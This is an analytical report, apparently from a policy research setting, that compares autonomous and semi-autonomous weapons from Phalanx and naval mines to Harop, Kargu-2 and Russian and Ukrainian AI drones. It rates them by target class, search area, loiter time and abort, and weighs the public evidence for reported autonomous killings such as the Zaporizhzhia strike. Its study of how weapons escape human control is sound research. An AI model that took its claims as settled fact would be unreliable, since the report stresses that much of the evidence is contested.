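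The trouble in 2003 was that the sky was full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, over 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. Patriot's two mistaken shootdowns amounted to about one per 20,000 sorties, but they were two of only 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, they would have been 0.2 per cent of engagements. How often an attack is wrong depends on the mix of targets and look-alikes, just as it does for a searching drone. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* makes a similar point, that automation would have made more sense under heavy missile attack. That suggests choosing the mode to fit the traffic and the threat, and changing it when they change, which requires commanders to notice.

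### Can preset limits replace an abort command?

Work thinks people can often call off a weapon or give it a new task, but he calls a blanket requirement for real-time supervision and the ability to deactivate a weapon in every case "neither realistic nor desirable". A data link costs money and gives the enemy something new to attack, so he relies instead on limits of space and time that people authorise beforehand. The Patriot record gives his view some support, since an abort command doesn't protect anyone if nobody uses it in time.

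The best counter-example is also from the Pentagon. LOCAAS, a munition for hunting missile launchers that was never fielded, had all the preset limits Work asks for, including a search area of 62 square miles. Officials still worried about mistaken attacks, particularly as the search grew longer or wider, and Work himself says a data link could have solved the problem.

A preset limit can replace a command to call off the attack if the attack ends before the crew's information is likely to change, as with a missile that searches for 40 seconds. It can't do so for a six-hour search among civilians, because nobody can list in advance every reason to stop.

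A crew could also combine the two by putting a time limit on the drone's permission to attack. The drone might search for ten minutes, and each message from the crew would start another ten. It could search for hours under supervision while the link worked, but would stop within ten minutes of the last message if the link was jammed. But an enemy with a good jammer could protect its launchers without shooting down any drones, so a commander under pressure would be tempted to extend the limit to an hour.

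## Where do air defences, mines and loitering munitions sit?

Armed forces had weapons that selected their own targets long before anyone trained image classifiers to find tanks. This section compares five older types: a ship's defensive gun, the naval mine, an American cruise missile and two Israeli loitering munitions. All five can be open-ended, but not all in the same respect.

### Phalanx: a small area and an off switch

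Phalanx is a radar-controlled gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, quotes the US Navy's description of it as a weapon that can search, detect, track, fire and check whether it destroyed the target, all on its own. In its automatic mode it therefore selects its own targets.

As Boulanin and Verbruggen explain, the software checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between two limits that the crew can adjust. It doesn't work out what the object is, so the target class is anything fast that is about to hit the ship. In practice the class is narrow, because little except a missile or an attacking aircraft behaves that way. But a friendly jet flying fast towards the ship would also fit, and short-range guns of this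 kind seldom carry the IFF equipment that might identify it.

The system can attack only within the gun's range, and that area moves with the ship. Its operating time is less tightly limited, because a crew in dangerous waters might leave it on for days. Somebody on board can switch it off at any moment, but that may not prevent a mistaken attack. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 5 kilometres in about 17 seconds, so an operator who needs ten seconds to understand the display has about seven left to object. Scharre and Horowitz accept that supervisors may be too late to stop a wrong attack. The supervisors can still prevent the next one, and because they are on the same ship, they can shut down the hardware if the software fails.

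Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets and missiles fired at a tank, leave people even less time to intervene. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires from at least 400 metres away, according to figures that Boulanin and Verbruggen cite. The crew cannot veto a shot in that time and can only turn the system off. Israel's Trophy system reportedly takes the cautious option of shutting down if it is on an uncrewed vehicle and loses contact with the remote operator.

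### Naval mines: a fixed place and no time limit

The crew that lays a magnetic mine chooses where it goes but not which ship sets it off, since a tanker can trigger it as easily as a destroyer. An ordinary mine can't be called off or given a new task, and it may stay dangerous for years. Live mines from the two world wars still turn up in the Baltic.

Scharre and Horowitz note that people usually leave mines out of the debate about autonomous weapons because mines are simple, predictable and stay where they are put. When an aircraft scatters mines, its crew knows the mined area but not the exact position of each mine. They add that control over a mine also depends on accurate records and on holding the territory around it. This seriously weakens the argument at sea, where a minefield marked on a navy's chart has tight geographic limits for that navy but not for a merchant captain who has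 never seen the chart.

Some mines can attack targets beyond the spot where they lie. When a ship or submarine passes, an encapsulated torpedo mine releases a torpedo that homes in on it. Scharre and Horowitz consider these mines closer to loitering munitions than to ordinary mines, and in 2015 they listed the PMK-2 model as in service with Russia and China. CAPTOR, an American mine of this type, covered a larger area than an ordinary mine but had a much narrower target class, since it attacked only submarines.

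### The anti-ship Tomahawk: a search beyond the horizon

The anti-ship Tomahawk entered service on American surface ships in 1982 and on submarines a year later, according to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association. An inertial system, which tracks the missile's own movements, guided it towards the target's expected position, and a radar seeker took over for the attack. The crew launched it at a particular ship, but the missile might have to search for that ship.

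CSIS puts the missile's range at 460 kilometres, about half an hour's flight at 900 kilometres an hour. In that time a ship moving at 30 knots can travel 28 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,500 square kilometres. If the sighting was already an hour old when the crew fired, the circle grows to about 22,000 square kilometres. A radar echo alone is a poor way to tell a destroyer from a freighter, and nobody could recall the missile if it found the wrong ship.

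The missile's main limit was its short flight time. A crew firing at an isolated group of warships in mid-ocean could also count on few other ships being nearby, but this depended on where the crew chose to fire, not on the missile.

The Navy removed the last of these missiles from its warships in 1994. The U.S. Naval Institute blames the difficulty of finding distant ships, which Scharre also described, and adds that a fast ship could move a long way during the missile's slow flight. The Institute doesn't mention concern about machines choosing targets. Still, poor information about a ship's location makes a missile more likely to miss it and hit another ship, so the military and humanitarian objections overlap here. According to CSIS, the Navy later converted the missiles to the Block IV version of the Tomahawk, which controllers can redirect in flight.

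### Harpy: one kind of target, hours of search

Israel developed the Harpy after its 1982 war in Lebanon, when it successfully used decoy drones and radar-homing missiles against enemy air defences. A later version, the Harpy NG, can carry several preset scenarios, and if it can't find the preferred target, it moves on to a secondary one. Its software can therefore change the target in flight, but only within priorities that people set beforehand.

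The Harpy's long, wide search is defensible mainly because its target class is narrow. Long searches produce many wrong strikes when many objects resemble the target, but few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher, makes this point in an article from The Verge, reprinted in Rešlová's teaching case for the ICRC, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, when he says that a child in the street won't be carrying a powerful radar. The argument covers only what the Harpy aims at, because a radar's signal carries no information about the people in a block of flats beside it.

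In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz found only one loitering munition in service that selected its own targets, the Harpy. Two years later Boulanin and Verbruggen counted four, all Israeli, including the Harpy's successor, the Harop. Britain, Germany and the United States had each started developing similar weapons and then stopped. Cost and technical problems contributed, but Boulanin and Verbruggen also cite the controversy over autonomous targeting as a key reason.

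### Harop: an operator who can call it off

Israel Aerospace Industries, which makes both weapons, has described them inconsistently. In June 2015 a company representative told Saxon by email that a person always takes part when the weapons acquire a target, and that current systems had no loitering mode. Yet the company's promotional material, which Saxon also quotes, advertised a Harpy that loiters for many hours and "operates autonomously, detecting, engaging and destroying emitting enemy radar". The email might make sense if the company counted the decision to launch as a person's part in acquiring the target. But if the words have their ordinary meaning, the two descriptions of the Harpy can't both be right, and outside accounts support the promotional one.

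The company's statement fits the Harop better, but only in one of its two modes. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the Harop can work entirely by itself, though apparently only to attack air defences. In the other mode it uses cameras and infrared sensors, and an operator watches and can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. The operator can then send the drone back to circling or order it to destroy itself.

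An operator also makes it practical to attack a wider class of targets. Azerbaijan's forces used Harops against Armenian positions in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, reportedly with a person in the loop. According to the Azerbaijani account that Boulanin and Verbruggen cite, the six targets included artillery, a runway and a bus full of volunteers. A radar-hunting profile would not match a bus. A camera could show one, but somebody had to know who was on board, and there is no record of whether the operator did. Azerbaijan used Harops again in the six-week war over the region in autumn 2020, and published accounts of that war also reveal little about what the operators could see or stop.

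India's use of the Harop in May 2025 is harder to reconstruct, because most of the details come from the two governments. Pakistan's military said it had brought down 25 of them by "soft-kill (technical) and hard-kill (weaponised) skills", according to Dawn's *All you need to know about Israel-made Harop drones used by India*. Indian official sources, quoted in a set of press cuttings from the defence research agency DRDO (2025), said Harops had destroyed air defences in Karachi and Lahore. The War Zone's *Israeli-Made Harop Attack Drones Launched By India By The Dozens, Pakistan Claims* (2025) reported videos that appeared to show Harop wreckage, but treated the numbers as not yet fully proven.

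Outside analysts could confirm little. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* notes that a fallen drone may have been jammed, failed or run out of fuel. It found only one public example of an Indian drone getting past Pakistani defences and causing damage. Wreckage shows that Harops flew, but not which mode they were in. India was hunting air defences, which is reportedly what the unsupervised mode is for. If India used the supervised mode instead, successful jamming would have left the operators unable to abort.

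### What happened with the Kargu-2 in Libya?

The best-known claim that a weapon selected human targets by itself comes from Libya's civil war. In March 2020 the UN-recognised government in Tripoli, supported by Turkish advisers and equipment, went on the offensive against Khalifa Haftar's forces. The equipment included the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter from the Turkish company STM that explodes close to its target. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself. STM advertises that the drone's onboard machine learning lets it attack targets such as a vehicle or a person.

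The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, wrote that supply convoys and retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Kargu-2, and by other loitering munitions. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", which it called "fire, forget and find". Some news outlets then suggested that killer robots might have hunted people down for the first time.

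The panel's words don't establish that. The word "or" leaves open that remotely piloted drones made the attacks. "Programmed" describes how people had set up the weapon, not what happened in any particular strike, and the two paragraphs on the fighting give no date, place or victim for a Kargu-2 attack. Even in an attack without a data link, an operator can choose the target and leave the drone to steer itself only over the last stretch. "Find" suggests the panel meant more than this, but the panel gave no evidence that a drone found a person.

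The Verge's otherwise careful article made the case look stronger by misreading the panel's text. It quotes the panel as noting that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones, but the phrase refers to Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems, which are vehicles with missiles and guns. Rocket launchers and howitzers were also firing in the offensive, so even confirmed deaths would be hard to attribute to one weapon.

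Experts read the passage differently. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the Kargu-2 could be used that way but that nobody outside knew whether it had been. Ismail Demir, then Turkey's chief defence procurement official, denied it. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying that Turkey could field the capability but that people control the final order. He had an obvious interest in denying the claim, and he was describing the rules of the Turkish armed forces, which don't show how Libyan units used the drone.

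Better evidence may never appear. As Kallenborn told The Verge, a Kargu-2 attacking autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Photographs of wreckage can't show which mode was used, although software logs or operators' testimony might.

In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), law professor Hitoshi Nasu argues that the search for a first victim misses the important question of whether the drone could be used lawfully. He thinks a commander could largely avoid the problem of telling fighters from civilians by using the drone only where no civilians are expected. But he accepts that a camera may not detect that a fighter is unconscious or has internal injuries. Restricting a weapon to a small area therefore can't make up for a target class that includes people.

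### Open on one dimension, closed on another

These weapons can't be ranked on a single scale from mission-bounded to open-ended, because their order depends on which dimension is compared, as it does for a mine and a Harpy. Phalanx may stay on far longer than an anti-ship Tomahawk could fly, but it protects a very small area and can be switched off. The Harop's rank on target selection and abort can change when its crew changes the mode.

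A weapon can be open on one dimension and closed on another, and designers and commanders have often tightened one to make up for openness on another. The Harpy searches for a long time but only for a narrow class of targets, while Phalanx's freedom to fire is limited to a small area with a crew on the spot. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, the ICRC similarly described existing autonomous weapons as mostly used against certain military objects, for limited periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. That description fits Phalanx, but the Harpy is not closely supervised and a mine has no time limit.

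The drifting contact mine is at least one counterexample. It explodes against any hull, drifts with the current, has no time limit unless its makers add one, and can't be recalled. It is bounded only in that it can't take on a new task. States put time limits on these mines in Hague Convention VIII of 1907, which forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of their users losing control of them, and requires anchored ones to become harmless as soon as they break loose. The convention did not end the danger from drifting mines.

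The pattern among weapons in service may also partly reflect which designs reached service. Official caution kept out LOCAAS, which nobody could have called off. Older sensors also imposed limits. In the 1980s, machines could recognise a radar signal much more easily than a lorry or a person, so often only a narrow target class worked. If technology was the main reason for the limits, better image recognition will weaken them. Stop Killer Robots already sees newer weapons covering larger areas for longer than earlier fixed defensive systems. The Kargu-2 has a short flight time, like other small quadcopters, but its advertised target class is far broader than the Harpy's.

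| Dimension | Phalanx (automatic mode) | Magnetic sea mine | Anti-ship Tomahawk | Harpy | Harop (supervised mode) | Kargu-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Software | The mine's trigger | Crew has a ship in mind; the seeker may find another | Software | Operator supervises and can refuse | Operator or software, depending on mode; unproven in Libya |
| Target class breadth | Fast objects heading for the ship | Any large steel hull | Ships | Radars in its library | Set by the crew: vehicles, artillery and others | Vehicles and people, according to its maker |
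| Geographic box | The gun's reach around the ship | One fixed spot | Up to thousands of square kilometres | Wide preset area | Wide preset area | Within reach of a small quadcopter |
| Loiter time | As long as the crew leaves it on | Possibly years | About half an hour's flight | Hours | Hours | Short, limited by its battery |
| Abort | Yes, though perhaps too late for the first shot | No | No | No | Yes, until seconds before impact, if the link works | Yes with a link, probably not without one |
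| Retasking | Software moves to the most urgent threat | No | Not by its crew | Later version moves down a preset list | By the operator | By the operator, with a link |

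## Where do the autonomous drones of the war in Ukraine sit?

Russia and Ukraine attack each other with large numbers of small explosive drones, and both jam radio links so heavily that drone makers have moved some of the pilot's work to onboard software. In most of these drones, a person still picks the target and the software only finishes the attack. In a few, the software reportedly picks the target as well. The evidence for these ranges from wreckage that journalists have photographed to one drone maker's claim.

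### The pilot picks the vehicle, the software finishes the attack

The typical weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that its pilot steers by live video. The link often fails near the end of the flight, because both armies put jammers with a reach of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and because hills and buildings block the signal. Terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to its target, gets the drone across that gap. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which the researcher Kateryna Bondar based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, describes how pilots use one common system:

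1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and searches for a target on the video.
2. The pilot finds a vehicle, confirms it as the target and locks the software onto it.
3. The software follows the vehicle in the camera's picture and steers towards it, even if it is moving.
4. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections. If it has failed, the drone carries on alone.

This drone is semi-autonomous under the American definitions because an operator selected the target vehicle. It is mission-bounded on most of the six dimensions. The exception is abort, because nobody can call the drone off once the link is lost.

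The software often has no target profile. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone. The standard version locks onto a moving object that contrasts with its background. The software doesn't classify the object, so it would follow a bus just as it would a tank. That is acceptable as long as the pilot's choice is sound and the lock holds. But if a civilian car crossed in front of the tank and the lock jumped to the car, the software could not detect the mistake.

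Longer lock distances reduce the pilot's role in the attack. CSIS reports that software once recognised targets from about 300 metres, now does so from about 1 kilometre in combat, and can reach 2 kilometres in the best conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers those distances in 11, 36 and 72 seconds. The pilot also sees less detail, because a vehicle 2 kilometres away fills only about a fortieth as much of the picture as it does at 300 metres. A pilot looking at a few grey pixels may have to rely on the software to identify them as a tank, and is then approving a recommendation more than choosing a target.

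### Do the hit rates hold up?

According to CSIS, letting software fly the drone raises the share of successful strikes from 10 to 20 per cent to 70 to 80 per cent. People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed with those figures, but the report does not include the counts they are based on, and some of the companies sell the software.

The report's other numbers provide a rough check. If 15 per cent of drones hit, a unit needs about seven drones for each hit (1 ÷ 0.15). At 75 per cent it needs 1.3. CSIS says that units now often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which is reasonably close. CSIS also says that strikes are "three to four times" more likely to succeed, but that fits only a unit that started at 20 per cent. A unit that started at 10 per cent would be seven or eight times as likely to succeed. The best pilots gain much less,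 since they typically succeeded 30 to 50 per cent of the time without help.

It is also unclear which flights the 70 to 80 per cent includes. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 60 get close enough for the pilot to lock onto something, and 45 hit. The success rate is 75 per cent of the drones that locked on but only 45 per cent of those launched. Either way, the figure measures how often drones got within what Ukrainian forces call a "reasonable radius" of the object the pilot picked, not how often the pilot picked the wrong object.

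Terminal guidance has spread quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Trench Art dates large-scale use on short-range quadcopters to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. The Strategist credits the fixed-wing drones with disrupting Russian supply lines more than 100 kilometres away. Bondar writes that every mass-produced Molniya, a Russian drone, comes with basic AI functions, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025.

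Makers' claims about what the software did in a particular strike deserve caution. The Russian company ZALA Aero says its Lancet loitering munition has hit fast Ukrainian naval drones, which some accounts took as a sign that its software can finish difficult attacks. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a person was steering.

Range is a poor guide to how open-ended a drone is. Ukraine's Lyutyi drones strike oil refineries deep inside Russia. One operator, describing a target more than 1,250 kilometres away, said he receives a 15- to 20-page plan that sets out each mission minute by minute. Such long-range drones usually follow routes with more than 1,000 waypoints, and a person flies most of the Lyutyi's final approach by hand. The drone crosses a large area but may attack only one object in it, so it has almost no search area. An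 FPV drone that can fly only a few kilometres is far more open-ended if it attacks whatever it finds there.

### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist in June 2026 that ten of his quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers about two years earlier, with nobody choosing the targets. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays his account, which he gave at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. In his account, the drones went to the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, neighbouring towns in eastern Ukraine, in a setting called "Terminator mode", with no video feed or radio link. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

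If this is accurate, the drones were autonomous by any common definition. Their software selected the targets, and nobody could stop an attack or change the task. The target class was also broad, though not literally "everything it sees", because a camera also picks up trees and rubble. The software must have had some profile of what to attack, and the reported victims suggest that it covered both people and vehicles. Nobody has published whether the software could distinguish Russian vehicles from Ukrainian ones, or a soldier who was fighting from one who was surrendering.

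The limits on area and time were tighter. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that everything found "in this particular area" would die, and Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes a search inside a defined area. People therefore chose the area, though its size isn't public. The battery presumably set the time limit, and in a small quadcopter it rarely lasts more than tens of minutes.

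This is almost the reverse of the Harpy, which searches widely for hours but attacks only radars. The safety of the Ukrainian test depended almost entirely on what the crew knew about one patch of ground, and the public accounts don't mention what checks anyone made before launch. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would rule out the test whatever the crew had checked.

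### How far to believe the account

UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence that the deaths happened this way. The Ukrainian government hasn't confirmed the test and probably won't, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). There is no published video, named unit or exact date.

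Kokhanovskyy also has something to gain. Smith describes him as a professional gamer and wealthy games entrepreneur who now has a drone startup. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), he thinks Ukraine should change its rules against fully autonomous targeting, and he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only at the last step. Drone makers do exaggerate. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted swarms of cooperating drones since 2021, but Bondar found no public evidence that anyone has fielded them. Still, Kokhanovskyy's account is plausible, though unproven, because he was describing something that embarrasses his own government, at an event its embassy hosted, and the results he reported were modest.

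His own numbers give about three known hits from ten drones. If each quadcopter could strike only once, the other seven may have missed, crashed, struck the same targets or hit something the inspection didn't find. Nobody was watching the video, so perhaps nobody knows. Because the inspection came afterwards, on a front line where other weapons were in use, it could show that soldiers were dead but not necessarily what had killed them.

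Later versions of the story are more definite than the original. "A couple of soldiers" became "two Russian soldiers" in one retelling and "at least two combatants" in another. Tom's Hardware's headline calls the deaths the first autonomous killings of humans, which ignores more than a century of deaths from mines. The claim makes sense only if it is limited to weapons that search for people.

The CSIS study of Ukraine is only weak evidence against the account. It concluded that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", and most of its interviews took place around or after the time of the alleged test, but a survey of common practice could easily miss a single secret trial. According to AVBrief, Kokhanovskyy's company hasn't repeated the test. One academic quoted by Tom's Hardware inferred that the attack must have shown the military value of keeping people involved. That is possible,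 but Ukraine's rules are another good reason not to repeat it.

### Ukraine's own rules

Ukraine's defence ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stage of an interception, UNITED24 Media reports. Small Wars Journal describes the rule as a ban on any use of AI in that stage. Taken literally, that would outlaw the terminal guidance that Ukraine buys in the thousands, so UNITED24 Media's version is more likely to be right.

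The rule covers only target selection, not the other five dimensions, and it is loose even on selection. A pilot who locks onto a vehicle a kilometre away and then loses the link has verified the target but can't verify it again during the final approach. CSIS found that Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, and that Ukrainians often use the term for any uncrewed vehicle. In August 2026, UNITED24 Media likewise found no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons.

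According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine officially fields no systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. That could be true even if the 2024 test took place, since testing a weapon once is different from issuing it to units. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) mentions his remark and adds that nobody has reported deaths from those tests. The tests are hard to reconcile with a ban on fully autonomous operation unless the ban exempts trials or attacks on equipment.

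The rule may not last. Officials at Kokhanovskyy's press event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". Russia shows no sign of adopting a similar limit. Bondar writes that a draft Russian AI law from March 2026 explicitly exempts defence and security.

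### The strike on a filling station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a filling station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. One of them killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times investigated the strike with Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. Meduza and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the findings.

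The drone was a version of the Molniya that investigators believe had no operator after launch. It compared the ground below with stored images to stay on its programmed course. Near the filling station, its software was supposed to recognise a propane tank and steer into it. The drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there, killing three people.

The strongest evidence that nobody was flying the drone is that the investigators found no antenna for contact with an operator. None of the group of about six drones was sending radio signals either. Russia also uses drones that a pilot flies through a fibre-optic cable, which need no antenna and send no radio signals. But the investigators would probably have noticed the trailing cable, and a piloted drone would have much less need for terrain images.

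The second piece of evidence is the software. Ukrainian officials said that the onboard computer wasn't encrypted, so experts could view the terrain images and read code showing which kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack. This is unusually good evidence about a weapon's target profile, which outsiders mostly have to infer from advertising or from what the weapon hit. But it shows only what the software could do, not what it registered in the last seconds of that flight.

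The computer is weaker evidence. Nvidia confirmed that photographs from the wreckage showed one of its small commercial modules, which cost a few hundred dollars and are also used in ordinary robots. The same kind of module could steer a drone towards a target that a pilot had picked.

The article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, though the reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two similar drones. All the investigators were Ukrainian, and no outsider has published a separate analysis of the code. Still, the case rests on physical objects that several people examined, so the evidence is much stronger than it is for the 2024 test.

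Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Bondar made the narrower claim that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. In April she had written that an earlier Russian drone, the V2U, had caused civilian casualties. Her two statements are compatible if those casualties were injuries.

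### One filling station or a kind of target?

Accounts differ on what the Russian operators chose, and the difference changes whether the weapon counts as mission-bounded or open-ended. In The Insider's summary, they sent the drone to a specific filling station, and the software picked a target there. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

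If the operators chose one filling station, the software could decide only which fuel tank to hit, much as a sensor fuzed weapon divides up a formation of battle tanks that a pilot has chosen. It would have searched one forecourt for perhaps a few seconds. The fuel tanks at one station look like a "specific target group" in the American sense, so the drone could well count as semi-autonomous, although most headlines called it fully autonomous. The operators may never have seen the fuel tanks, but an old photograph would be enough because fixed tanks don't scatter as an armoured column does.

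If they chose only a category, propane tanks, and a part of the city, the software would decide which filling station to attack as well as which tank. The drone would be autonomous and its box would be much larger, and a similar tank at any depot or in any back yard might match. The same code could support either mission, depending on the route and the attack permission that people loaded before launch.

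The published facts fit the first reading better. The drones had a programmed course, and Meduza describes an operator choosing a particular place such as a filling station. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that operators programmed the drone to destroy tanks "at a gas station", so he may mean only that they never picked an individual tank or person. If Ukraine published the loaded route, that could settle the question, because it would show whether the course ended at that station. The code might show whether the drone could attack a tank it passed on the way.

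The two readings also overlap if the drone gets lost. A drone that drifted from its assigned station to another would probably recognise the tanks there too, so only its navigation would limit it to the station its operators chose.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks, "Who intended those deaths?", and argues that a treaty should fill the gap left by existing law, which depends on individual intent. His argument is strongest if the operators chose only a category of target, because they might not have known which neighbourhood the drone would attack. If they chose one station, the gap looks smaller, because they would have decided to blow up fuel tanks in a city, where the risk to people nearby was obvious. It was also up to them to judge whether the station was a military objective, whatever software the drone carried.

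The tanks also show that a narrow target class isn't necessarily a safe one. "Propane tanks" is a much narrower class than "vehicles", but they are ordinary civilian objects and often stand close to people. The ICRC's suggestion of limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature would exclude them.

### How common is the autonomous Molniya?

Ukraine says that Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. On 3 July, three days before the fatal strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, said that Russia had begun using an autonomous, AI-equipped Molniya there on a large scale, according to the Ukrainian news site DSnews. He gave no numbers, and he may have been describing the same flights that Ukraine calls tests.

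Beskrestnov also warned that drone detectors no longer help. Many detectors pick up the radio signals between a drone and its pilot, and a drone with no link sends none. Removing the radio therefore removes a warning for people on the ground as well as the operator's chance to abort. Other defences still work. Days later Ukraine shot down one of the drones, the first confirmed interception of the autonomous version, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). The drone had to be detected before it could be shot down, so the title's claim that it can't be detected applies to radio detectors at most.

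The name "Molniya" therefore doesn't show how open-ended a drone is. The pilot-locked and autonomous versions may be hard to tell apart in the air, and a report of a "Molniya strike" without wreckage doesn't establish which one was used.

### V2U: probably autonomous, with many blanks

Russia's V2U, a small drone with attack and reconnaissance versions, is the most fully documented earlier candidate. Ukrainian specialists took apart intercepted V2Us and found enough computing power to run recognition software, but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drone in flight. Bondar also cites the drone's behaviour in combat, including what appeared to be independent target selection, and writes that groups of V2Us seem to coordinate through visual markings.

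Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. Her caution is sensible, because the missing radio parts don't by themselves show whether a person or software chose the target. A drone with no radio link could also fly to a preprogrammed point, as many older missiles do. If V2Us repeatedly hit vehicles that had moved after launch, software must have found them. Bondar mentions independent target selection in her summary but doesn't count such strikes, and most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian specialists and soldiers.

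The battery version can fly 40 to 60 kilometres, and a petrol version more than 100. At 60 kilometres an hour, the battery version's longest flight would last about an hour. If its crew let it search anywhere ahead of the front within its range, the search box could cover about 2,500 to 5,700 square kilometres. That is an outer limit, since a drone that has flown 50 kilometres has little energy left for searching, and crews probably set much smaller areas.

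The largest gap in public descriptions of the V2U is what counts as a target. They don't specify whether its software looks for armoured vehicles, any vehicle or people, or how it treats an object that it can't identify. The drone's place on target class breadth is therefore a guess.

### Monokhrom: a computer and little else

The evidence for the S-71M Monokhrom, a new Russian cruise missile, is weaker still. According to The Insider, Ukraine's military intelligence agency announced on 12 August 2026 that it had found the same type of Nvidia module in one, and markings date that module to March 2025. This shows that the missile carries a computer that can process camera images.

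Monokhrom might use its computer to compare the ground with a map, to steer towards a building chosen by planners, or to search for its own targets. The first two uses would leave it mission-bounded. Bondar's study counted 705 AI-relevant components in Russian uncrewed systems, including processors, memory and sensors, and even the pilot-locked Molniya processes its own camera images. Such computers are now too common for their presence to show that a weapon is autonomous. For the Molniya, investigators could also point to missing antennas and readable code. No comparable evidence is public for Monokhrom, so the missile can't yet be placed on any of the six dimensions with confidence.

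### Which limits have loosened?

The table compares the cases with enough evidence to classify. The Zaporizhzhia drone has two columns because its classification depends on what its operators chose.

| Dimension | Pilot-locked drone | 2024 test | Zaporizhzhia, if people chose one station | Zaporizhzhia, if people chose a category | V2U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Pilot | Software | People chose the station, software the tank | Software | Probably software |
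| Target class breadth | Whatever the pilot locks onto | People and vehicles, at least | Propane tanks at the station | Any similar tank | Unknown |
| Geographic box | Within about 2 km of the lock | A set area of unknown size | One filling station | Part of a city | Unknown, within 40 to 60 km |
| Loiter time | Seconds to about a minute after the lock | Probably minutes | Probably seconds | Probably minutes | Probably under an hour |
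| Abort | Only while the link works | No | No | No | Apparently not |
| Retasking | By the pilot, before the lock | No | No | No | Not by people |
| Evidence | Many interviews and wide use | One drone maker's account | Wreckage and code, examined by Ukrainians | Same evidence, less natural reading | Wreckage and observed behaviour |

Limits on target selection, target class and abort have loosened, though unevenly. Software chooses individual targets in at least one Russian design and probably two, and it did so in a Ukrainian test if Kokhanovskyy is right. The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia looked for a type of civilian object, while the ones in the Ukrainian test reportedly attacked people. Abort has loosened most widely, because even a pilot who has locked the software onto a tank cannot call off the attack once the link fails. That loss of control lasts seconds, whereas drones without a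 radio cannot be called off at any point in the flight.

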